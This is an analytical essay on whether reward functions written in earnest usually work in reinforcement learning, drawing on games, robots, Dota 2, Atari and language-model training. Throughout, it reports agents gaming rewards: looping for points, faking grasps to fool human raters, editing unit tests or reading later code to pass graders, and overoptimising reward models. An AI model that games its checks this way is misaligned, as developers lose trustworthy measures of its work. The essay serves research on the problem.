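# Do Most Natural Proxy Rewards Work Well Enough in Practice?

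## What a natural proxy reward is and what counts as its failure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot body or a folder of program code. A reward function gives a numerical score to what the agent did, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many repetitions produce a policy, which is a settled way of choosing an action in each situation. The designers' intentions affect this training only to the extent that the score captures them.

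The true objective is what designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy reward is a computable stand-in that they train on. In chess the two are the same, since a program that earns +1 for a win is rewarded for exactly what its designers want. Few tasks are like this. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and much else. Much of this is hard to measure, and each part has to be weighted against the others, so designers use a proxy instead.

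Sometimes designers can measure the true objective but cannot train on it, because success is too rare. A player wins NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent never gets near one, so a reward given only for winning leaves the algorithm nothing to learn from. Researchers usually train on the game's running score instead, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from machine-learning research, reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

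Unit tests are the usual proxy when a language model learns to write software. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the common set-up. Developers take a real bug report from a public code repository, reset the code to its state before the repair, and give the model the report. A grader (the program that scores the attempt) then runs hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing them only approximates a correct fix, because a model can also pass by deleting or altering the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, or ending the program early with a success signal.

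Nobody can write a rule for qualities such as a polite tone, though most people recognise them. Designers instead show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict the answers. They then use its predictions as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In an early robotics experiment, people judged from video whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the researchers had to add visual cues for depth.

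All three proxies involve the same tradeoff, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes when introducing a benchmark for methods of writing rewards. A reward that is easy to learn from may fit the designer's intent badly, and one that fits well may be too sparse to learn from.

### The boat race

The standard example of a proxy going wrong comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training agents on computer games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and, preferably, ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course.

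The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained agent did not finish. It circled in an isolated lagoon, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

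In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own, and the researchers adopted them because they looked like a sensible measure of racing, not to set a trap. Later retellings blur this a little. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from DeepMind, presents the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add to guide learning. In the same OpenAI post, Clark and Amodei add that convenient proxies like this often serve their purpose and sometimes produce unwanted or even dangerous behaviour, but they give no figures for how often either happens.

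### Four ways that training on a proxy can end

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that defeats the true objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published a few months before the boat race became public, described it as a clever "easy" solution that formally maximises the objective function but perverts the designer's intent. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for much the same thing. In their example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. Agents can also exploit flaws in the environment, as when a simulated walker used a flaw in the physics to hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

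The gap between an imperfect proxy and what its designers intended often never matters. Dharna and colleagues remark that the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had no lagoon. The score would have been just as poor a definition of racing, but the benchmark would have recorded a competent racing agent.

The gap between the proxy and the intended goal may also make the result worse, but only by an amount the designers can accept. For example, a boat might swerve to hit a few extra targets and finish second. Laidlaw and colleagues allow for this case when they discuss language models: if optimising the proxy gave mediocre but not obviously bad answers, they would not necessarily call it hacking.

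The agent can also fail without exploiting the score. It may fail to learn, as a NetHack agent might if it were rewarded only for winning. Or it may learn a behavior that works in training but fails elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen even when the specification is correct. In an example from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a game character receives reward if and only if it collects a coin. If the coin were always at the far right of the level during training, a policy of running right would earn full reward in training but run past a coin placed anywhere else.

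Bad generalisation differs from hacking in how the reward function would score the bad behaviour. Running past the coin is bad generalisation because it earns nothing, whereas circling in the lagoon is hacking because it earns more than racing does. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a flawed reward can produce similar failures when the proxy gives good results in training and diverges from the objective only in new situations. Both faults can also occur in one system. Still, a count of how often proxies get hacked has to leave out agents that never learned and agents that behaved correctly until the setting changed, or it will measure the general difficulty of machine learning.

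Side effects are harder to classify. Amodei and colleagues treat them separately from reward hacking. In their example, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way. The robot has done the job without gaming the reward, and its owners may find the damage tolerable. But if the damage is bad enough that they would rather have had no robot, the robot has scored highly while defeating their objective, which counts as a failure under the broad definition above.

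### Natural and constructed proxies

A natural proxy reward is one that a designer wrote or adopted in earnest to get a task done. The CoastRunners score qualifies, although OpenAI did not invent it. A constructed proxy is one that an experimenter made flawed on purpose to study failure. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a typical one. It studied what happens to a language model after it has learned to hack, so it needed hacking to occur. The researchers made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect, so that a correct program fails and a cheating one can pass. They also built a version with the loopholes closed, as a control.

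Such experiments are useful for many questions, including what hacking does to a model and which countermeasures work, but they cannot show how often rewards written in earnest are hacked. That rate is the share of proxies that contain a flaw within the agent's reach, multiplied by the share of those in which training finds and exploits the flaw. An experimenter who plants a flaw fixes the first share at 100 per cent. Suppose that models exploit 60 per cent of planted flaws. If one earnest proxy in twenty has a reachable flaw, the overall rate is 3 per cent; if half of them do, it is 30 per cent. Both figures assume that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which may not be true.

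Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction in choosing their anecdotes. They mostly exclude tests staged to see whether a system will resort to manipulation, and keep to surprises that arose while researchers were pursuing something else. Their cases are therefore natural, but they don't establish a failure rate, which depends on what one counts and over which population.

A proxy reward can also be natural after its designers have revised it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected designers' accounts of how they arrived at the reward functions in eight papers on automated driving. In all eight cases, the designers started with a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or terms by hand, through trial and error, until the agent learned a policy that satisfied them. A published reward function may therefore have gone through many drafts, but it is still a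 natural proxy because its designers wanted a car that drives.

### What "adequate" asks for

A proxy reward is adequate if optimising it as hard as is done in practice produces behaviour that its designers find acceptable by the true objective. If T is how well a policy does by that objective, an adequate proxy must lead to a policy with T above a threshold b set by the designers. The policy doesn't need the highest possible T, which a perfect proxy would achieve.

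Say the best possible T is 100 and the designers are content with 70. If training on the proxy reaches a policy with a T of 80, the proxy is adequate, even though the policy is 20 points below the best. Suppose another policy, which training never found, would have scored higher on the proxy but had a T of 10. The proxy is still adequate, because adequacy concerns only the policy that training reaches. It would fail a formal test that considered every possible policy, but so would nearly every other proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves this for its notion of an unhackable reward.

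The drawback of this weak requirement is that the same reward function stops being adequate if a better algorithm does find the policy with a T of 10. Krakovna and colleagues make this point about slight misspecifications, which a poor algorithm may miss and a very good one may exploit through some intricate solution. Adequacy depends on both the reward and the amount of optimisation applied to it, so a verdict reached with last year's training methods may not hold for newer ones.

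Whether a proxy counts as a failure also depends on the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hacked when optimising it leads to a worse result on the true objective than a base policy, which is the ordinary behaviour the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy, such as typical human driving. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare a system with what would have happened had nobody deployed it, and call anything worse than that detrimental. They object to judging every system against the best possible result, since a suboptimal system can still be beneficial. Both baselines are low for an engineer's purposes. A team that has paid for a long training run is unlikely to accept behaviour that merely matches what it had before, so a proxy can be inadequate to its designers without being hacked in Laidlaw's sense.

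People may also disagree about T itself. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated clips of simulated robots on whether each robot had completed its task and whether it had moved as they expected, which they called naturalness. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on completion but only 0.54 on naturalness. Of 67 learned policies for a humanoid robot told to walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. Some of these policies may be adequate if the true objective is to cover ground, but none is if the objective is to walk the way a person walks. Other cases are harder to dispute. A simulated care robot scored well on a reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one moment it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

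### The two positions

One view is that most natural proxy rewards are adequate, in that designers who seriously try to write a good reward usually get behaviour they find acceptable. On this view, reward hacking is real but uncommon, and ordinary testing and revision can keep it in check.

Opponents argue that the known successes are little evidence of how often a proxy chosen in good faith fails, because those rewards were selected from all the ones people have tried and were heavily repaired. They also expect failures to become more common as models become more capable, because a more capable model can exploit flaws that a weaker one never reached.

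## The case from games, simulated control and robots

The optimistic view rests mainly on a long run of successes. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists tasks on which reinforcement learning has equalled or exceeded human performance, including backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Stratego, several video games (Atari titles, StarCraft II, Dota 2, Gran Turismo), manipulating a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, and managing data-centre cooling. If the rewards people write in earnest usually went wrong, such a long list would be hard to explain.

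### What advocates of reward maximisation claim

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the best-known defence of reward as a basis for AI, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It adds that the emergence of intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward. For example, an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles, or build a corporation that collects them to do this really well. The paper's claim is different from the optimistic view, although the two are easy to confuse.

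This means an agent could develop similar abilities under many different rewards, but its designer might still not get the outcome they wanted. Someone who wanted a few pebbles for a garden path would not want the agent to dig a quarry. The CoastRunners boat also learned real skills, but it did not race. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis could therefore be true whether proxies mostly work or mostly fail.

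Silver and Sutton come closer to the optimistic view. They want future agents to learn from signals that the world supplies, such as heart rate, exam results, energy consumption or profit. If a user asks to get fitter, the agent might get a proxy reward computed from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust how the reward combines these signals, so that a misaligned reward function can "often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". They argue that this would work even in the thought experiment of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, because people would show concern and the reward would change before the resources ran out. They also say that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. Their claim is about rewards that somebody keeps correcting, and they do not estimate how often a reward works as first written.

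Neither paper, then, argues that most natural proxies are adequate. The following argument is a reconstruction from the record to which they appeal:

1. For many tasks, designers wrote or adopted a simple reward in earnest, without trying to close every loophole.
2. Learning algorithms optimised those rewards hard, often past human skill, so any exploit within easy reach would probably have turned up.
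3. In most of these tasks, the trained agent did what its designers wanted.
4. The tasks resemble the ones for which designers will write rewards in future.
5. So a reward written in earnest is usually adequate, and hacking is the exception.

Much of the argument's strength comes from the second premise, because a weak agent may miss a loophole. An agent that beats every human player has explored the game further than its designers have. If it still plays the game as they intended, their reward has passed a demanding test. The second and third premises can be checked against individual cases, but whether the fourth holds depends on how researchers chose their tasks.

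### Winning is not a proxy for winning

Go and chess are the most famous examples but the least relevant. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for both games, received a reward of 0 at every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. That reward is the objective itself rather than a proxy for it, so the program could fall short of what its designers wanted only by playing badly.

Silver and colleagues use the case to show that a program rewarded only for the result can learn openings, the use of unusual shapes, and safe play when it is ahead. That was surprising, but it has no bearing on how often proxies fail. The same is true of backgammon, poker and Stratego, where a program also trains on the result that the rules define. It is almost true of AlphaProof, a more recent system in Silver and Sutton's account, which generated about a hundred million proofs by interacting with a formal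 proving system. A proof that such a system accepts solves the problem unless the checker has a bug or somebody translated the problem into formal language wrongly.

A success can support the third premise only if the reward differed from the objective and somebody checked the objective without relying on the reward. This rules out much of the list. Silver and Sutton describe the tasks of that period as closed problems with "singular, precisely defined rewards", and say that the agents did not progress to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. They are explaining why the field turned to language models for a time, but their point also limits the argument above, because designers most need proxies where they cannot define the objective precisely.

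### Dota 2

The strongest single case for the optimists is OpenAI Five, which learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy the main building in each other's base. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) state the objective as maximising the probability of beating professional players. A game lasts about 45 minutes and each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions, so a reward for the final result alone would give very little information about which decisions had mattered.

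The designers therefore rewarded the heroes for things that good players try to do. Each hero received 5 points when its team won, 0.006 for every unit of gold it gained, 0.002 for every unit of experience, and up to 2 for recovering health. It lost 1 point for dying. It also lost 0.6 for killing an enemy hero, because the gold and experience from a kill already earned it a large reward. The designers drew up this list once, from their knowledge of the game, and report that it worked fairly well with minor tweaks.

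These numbers make reward hacking possible. Before any sharing between teammates, a hero gained as much reward from about 833 units of gold (5 / 0.006) as from the bonus for winning. A team that was ahead might have delayed winning to keep collecting gold, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept hitting targets.

Part of the design worked against this. The system subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so gold counted only to the extent that one side gained more of it than the other. The reward also borrowed loosely from a method called potential-based shaping. In its pure form, this method rewards the agent when some measure of how promising its situation is rises, and penalizes the agent when the measure falls. An agent that circles back to where it began therefore gains nothing from the shaping, which rules out exploits like the boat's. But Berner and colleagues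 warn that the method's guarantees do not cover their version. One reason is that a hero kept its reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold.

The evidence that the agent met the true objective is unusually good, because it consists of games won rather than points earned. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to learn whether inventive opponents could beat it consistently. The system won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that human teams abandoned. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

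Two further results bear on whether optimising the reward harder would have made the agent worse at winning. Berner and colleagues trained a skilled agent further with a longer time horizon, so that it gave weight to rewards up to 6 to 12 minutes ahead instead of 3, and it won more often. They also trained a second agent from scratch using the project's final settings, and it went on to win over 98 per cent of its games against the finished OpenAI Five. If the agents had been exploiting a gap between points and victory, further training should have made them win less often at some stage.

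The researchers suspect that the shaped reward affected how the system played. Early in training, it favoured large group fights over gathering resources. When it gained an early lead at that stage, however, it tended to win in under 20 minutes rather than prolong the game to collect gold. The project also restricted the game to 17 of the 117 heroes and used hand-written scripts for some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items. These simplifications may have removed some opportunities to exploit the reward, as well as some of the difficulty. Even so, optimising a hand-weighted proxy produced a system that beat the best human players, as its designers wanted.

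### Atari

The Atari benchmark includes more than sixty games, while Dota 2 is only one, so Atari is the closest this record comes to a count of how often natural proxy rewards work. Researchers train agents on these games, which were made for a 1970s console, usually using the same learning method for all of them. The reward is based on changes in the on-screen score.

Whether that score is a proxy depends on what one wants from the agent. For people who compete for Atari world records, the score is the objective itself, as winning is in Go. But if a designer wants the agent to play the game as it was meant to be played, the score is a proxy, and a table of high scores cannot show that the agent succeeded. The CoastRunners boat would appear in such a table as a superhuman racer, so somebody has to watch the agent play to see whether it is doing what the designer wanted.

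A second gap exists between the score on the screen and the reward used in training. Many Atari agents learn from clipped rewards, which limit each gain or loss to between −1 and 1. Clipping helps one algorithm handle games that award single points as well as games that award thousands. It also makes the training reward clearly a proxy, and the real score can serve as an independent check on the result.

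Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained a leading algorithm, Rainbow, and an improved version of it on 61 games, for 200 million frames per game. They compared the results with human world records, which exist for 58 of the games. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the world record is 100, the improved agent's median was about 3 per cent, and it beat the record in four games. Earlier reports gave much higher percentages because they set 100 per cent at the score of a much weaker human player. On that scale, Rainbow's median was 200 per cent and the median for the world records was 4,400. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that later agents also remained far from superhuman by several measures, including how efficiently they learned.

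Most of this shortfall is unrelated to hacking. In Riverraid, for example, a plane can shoot a fuel container for immediate points or collect the fuel and fly for longer. Agents did not learn the value of the fuel, so they died early and scored poorly in the game.

Five games are harder to classify. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites three of the five as instances of reward hacking.

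The label "reward hacking" fits less well here than in the boat race, where looping scored higher than finishing. The Bank Heist loop led to a poor score, and Toromanoff and colleagues describe these cases as agents that settle early on a small, steady reward and pursue it for the rest of training. Such an agent is stuck if judged by the game's score, but it looks more like a reward hacker if judged by the clipped reward, because a large prize further on is worth no more than another small bonus. The researchers suspect this happens in Kangaroo in particular, where the agent collects easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the next.

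Bowling is a clearer case of hacking. Researchers had adopted reward clipping to make learning easier. Clipping reduces the single 300-point reward for ten strikes in a row to 1, but it leaves intact the many small rewards for knocking pins down one at a time. The agent learned to avoid strikes and spares, so it did well on the clipped reward but bowled badly.

In Tennis and Pitfall, agents learned to do almost nothing. The Tennis agent did not serve, because early attempts at play lose many more points than they win, and it could avoid losing any by never starting the match. One could call this an exploit or a failure to explore.

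The five looping games are about 8 per cent of the 61. Adding Bowling raises the share to 10 per cent, and adding Tennis and Pitfall as well raises it to 13. These figures support the optimists' view reasonably well, especially since all 61 games used the same crude reward rule. A designer who cared about Bowling, for example, could have stopped clipping its scores.

But the figures are a weak basis for estimating how often exploits occur. Toromanoff and colleagues mention the loops in a short closing discussion of why their agents scored so badly, and describe no systematic inspection of how the agent played each game. They would have been less likely to notice exploits that produced a respectable score, so the true number may be higher. For most games they trained the agent only once, and another run might have found a loop or missed one. The second premise is also doubtful here, because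 an agent that has covered 3 per cent of the distance to the world record has not searched the game thoroughly. Its failure to find an exploit is only mild evidence that none exists.

A game score can understate or overstate an agent's skill. In Asterix, the emulator (the software that imitates the old console) subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million, so an agent playing almost perfectly could end with a lower score than a weaker one. Because the emulator is deterministic, an agent can also reach a high score by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, Toromanoff and colleagues made the game repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time.

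### The same games with a learned reward

Atari agents can fail when researchers replace the game's score with a less direct reward. Pan and colleagues collect several cases in which agents trained on a model's prediction of reward and were checked against the real score. In Pong, a table-tennis game, an agent with a learned reward hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. Pong's score counts points won, so an agent trained on it would have had no reason to keep a rally going. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained against a frozen reward predictor eventually achieved high predicted scores and low real ones.

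A frozen predictor is especially easy to exploit because nobody corrects its errors once the agent starts to exploit them. The summary also doesn't give the number of games tried, so these cases don't add to the count above. They are useful as a comparison because the console and the games stayed the same, and only how closely the reward matched the objective changed.

Game-playing agents can abandon the intended task altogether. Pan and colleagues also describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. When no penalty kept the hiders inside the play area, they learned to avoid being caught by running away from the seekers endlessly instead of hiding.

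In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, however, a deliberately misspecified reward sometimes worked. They rewarded the plane in Riverraid for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true objective. They expected a mismatch, since the game awards points for destroying enemies. But larger networks generally flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the score rose along with the proxy. Some agents instead found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where it survives without going anywhere. This proxy doesn't count as a natural one, because the researchers designed it to be wrong. The experiment still shows that a misspecified reward can lead to the right behaviour, and that the same reward can be adequate in one training run and hacked in another.

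### Walking, grasping and cooling

Simulated locomotion has a similar problem to Atari scores. Designers commonly reward a simulated body for moving forward, and adjust the reward for staying upright and for the effort it uses. Measured speed is enough to confirm success if they only want the body to cover ground, but if they want it to walk, someone has to look at the gait. Counting successes by score alone would include the high-scoring humanoid policies, described earlier, that raters found unnatural.

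Evidence from physical robots has one advantage over evidence from simulations, because robots cannot exploit errors in a simulator's physics when working with real objects. Silver and colleagues cite robot arms that learned from camera images to maximise successful grips. The arms learned to separate one object from a pile, adjust a poor grasp and follow a moving object, without separate rewards for these skills. The reward is very close to the objective, since the designers wanted the robots to pick things up.

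How easily a robot arm can fake a grip depends on how the system detects one. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp its object had the same objective, but its reward came from human judgements. An arm whose reward depends on actually holding the object has far less room for deception. Silver and Sutton draw a similar distinction when they recommend "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences, over rewards based on a person's prior judgement of the action. Their main reason is that human judgement limits what an agent can discover. A grounded reward helps against hacking to the extent that it measures the consequence the designers care about. A reward for solving a Rubik's cube easily meets this condition, because anyone can see whether the colours match.

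Data-centre cooling passes the test only in part. In the title of its 2016 announcement, which Silver and Sutton cite, Google DeepMind put the reduction in Google's cooling bill at 40 per cent. A lower bill is a real consequence, measured outside the training process, and surely one that Google wanted. But the bill would also fall if a controller let the servers run too hot. The objective is to save energy while keeping the machines within safe temperatures, so confirming that the controller met it also requires a record of the machines' temperatures.

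## The case from language models trained by reinforcement learning

A game-playing agent usually trains on one reward, but a language model trains on thousands of small ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero. The run took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and went through the data 1.6 times, so it used about 208,000 distinct questions, each with a known answer or a set of tests. Optimists point out that training on so many rewards did not produce a model that was good at passing checks and poor at everything else, as it should have if most rewards written in earnest failed.

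### Reward models and graders

Commercial training uses two main kinds of proxy. One is the reward model, the network that predicts people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gives each response a score, and developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 88 per cent if A leads by 2 points.

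An automatic grader checks a result against a standard fixed in advance. R1-Zero had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a box so that a simple rule could compare it with the correct answer. For programming problems, the grader compiled the code and ran it on test cases. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI, give examples from office work. In one, a model builds a pivot table in a simulated spreadsheet program and the grader compares it with a reference solution. Some graders are language models that mark an attempt against written criteria. As with reward models, the model being trained can learn to exploit errors in their judgement.

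### How one task is scored

Another of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of a holiday-rental website. The prompt asks for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. The model receives a structured description of each page, navigates the site by clicking and typing, and then names a listing. The grader checks this answer. Suppose it returns 1 for the right listing and 0 for any other, regardless of how the model searched.

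The learning algorithm then compares several attempts at the same task. DeepSeek's uses 16 attempts and gives each one an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task.

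If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one does. The advantage is the same whether the model searched properly or guessed.

### The argument from transfer

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over its training. Optimists conclude that most of the reward must have gone to attempts that really solved the problem. A trick depends on a flaw in the grader, such as a test file that the model can edit, so a model that earned most of its reward through tricks should not get better at tasks whose graders lack that flaw.

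Later in the same project, Guo and colleagues trained an intermediate version of their next model, R1, on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 66.1 to 70.7 per cent, a less impressive gain given that R1-Zero had already scored 75.8. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, rose from 39.6 to 44.6 per cent, although the team had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering. On ArenaHard, where another language model judges answers to general requests, its score fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

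These are the company's own measurements, and most of the benchmarks check a final answer or run tests, much as the training did. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and this would not show up in either the training reward or the AIME score. A much stronger test would be to have outside mathematicians mark the model's proofs on new problems line by line.

A trick can also transfer when two graders share a flaw. One researcher told Barber and Denain that models may cheat on coding tasks by looking up a solution or by reading later versions of the code, which already contain the fix. Barber and Denain point to an example of a model reading later versions on SWE-bench Verified, so part of a gain on that benchmark could come from better cheating.

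Even if the gains are real, they don't rule out a substantial failure rate. If R1-Zero had exploited the grader on 5 per cent of its questions, or about 10,000 tasks, the other 95 per cent would still have taught it mathematics. A trick that doesn't work on a benchmark does little to lower the score there. Transfer is good evidence that models don't hack most graders, but they could still hack a substantial minority. A lack of transfer would be equally hard to interpret. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks transfer less well to other abilities, but this may only mean that mathematics is a narrow skill.

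Optimists can also cite how much laboratories spend on training tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and their article cites a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. A company would be unlikely to pay that much for tasks that mostly taught its models to cheat. But the interviewees also said that resistance to reward hacking is the most important mark of quality and takes many revisions to achieve, so the spending is evidence about graders that have already been revised.

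### Why solving the problem might be the easiest route

The optimists' main explanation starts from what a language model can do before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's base model had been trained on so much mathematics and code that it could already produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened. This kind of algorithm can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces. If genuine attempts often succeed and exploits are rare, nearly all the reward goes to genuine attempts.

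Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 20 per cent of its attempts and finds an exploit by chance in 0.1 per cent. Honest solutions then earn 200 times as much total reward as exploits. If the model solves a harder task honestly in only 2 per cent of attempts, the ratio falls to 20 to 1. If a task has no valid solution, any reward comes from cheating or a lucky error.

This makes the explanation weakest on the hardest tasks, and laboratories choose to train on hard ones. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum success rate of about 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said developers might discard a task once the model solved it about 70 per cent of the time. The ratio can also change during training. Once the model has found an exploit that always works, that exploit earns more reward on average than an honest method that still fails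 half the time.

The second explanation is that developers limit the optimisation. A model may never learn to exploit its reward if training stops soon enough or keeps the model close to its starting point. This explanation applies best to reward models, for which researchers have measured the effect of optimising too far.

### The rise and fall of true quality

The classic experiment is reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models at a time, and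 used the gold model's scores to measure whether the responses were really improving.

At first, the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Later it fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is a true-reward drop. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that the language model had started producing responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. The researchers had seen such overlong answers in other experiments.

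They measured how far a model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The simplest way to optimise is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score. This gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

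R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and the starting score is 0. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(α − β log d).

Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. A team that moderately overshoots the peak would therefore still have a better model than it began with.

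Two of the findings support the optimists. Larger reward models, and those trained on more judgements, allowed a higher gold score. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one didn't over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. But they compared only two sizes, and they considered both models too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically. They warn that the trends may not hold for more capable models. The gold score also can't be used to detect cases where human raters prefer a response that only looks good.

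A similar curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to results from methods that train a language model directly on preferences. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### What a penalty for drifting does

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. If r is a response's proxy score and c is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for that response by e^(r/c), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the starting model would produce an exploit once in a million attempts, the exploit must score about 14c higher than a response that was nearly certain at the start to become equally common.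 A strong penalty therefore keeps such exploits rare, but it does the same to good answers that the starting model rarely gave.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the language model had drifted, and adding a penalty didn't improve the score at any given amount of drift. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

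How much drift is safe depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a simplified mathematical model where the true quality of responses follows a bell curve. With M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Setting K below log M wastes information in the data, while setting it above log M brings no further true improvement and risks over-optimisation.

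Aouad and colleagues then repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For their smallest reward model, the predicted formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57 per cent for a straight line in M, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40 per cent, so the returns to data are very low. However, they picked or reweighted existing responses rather than training a model by reinforcement learning.

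### Why DeepSeek chose rules for reasoning

Guo and colleagues used fixed rules to compute rewards for reasoning tasks, giving equal weight to a correct answer and to the required format. They avoided reward models because they had observed that such models are vulnerable to hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model would also have required more computing power and complicated the process.

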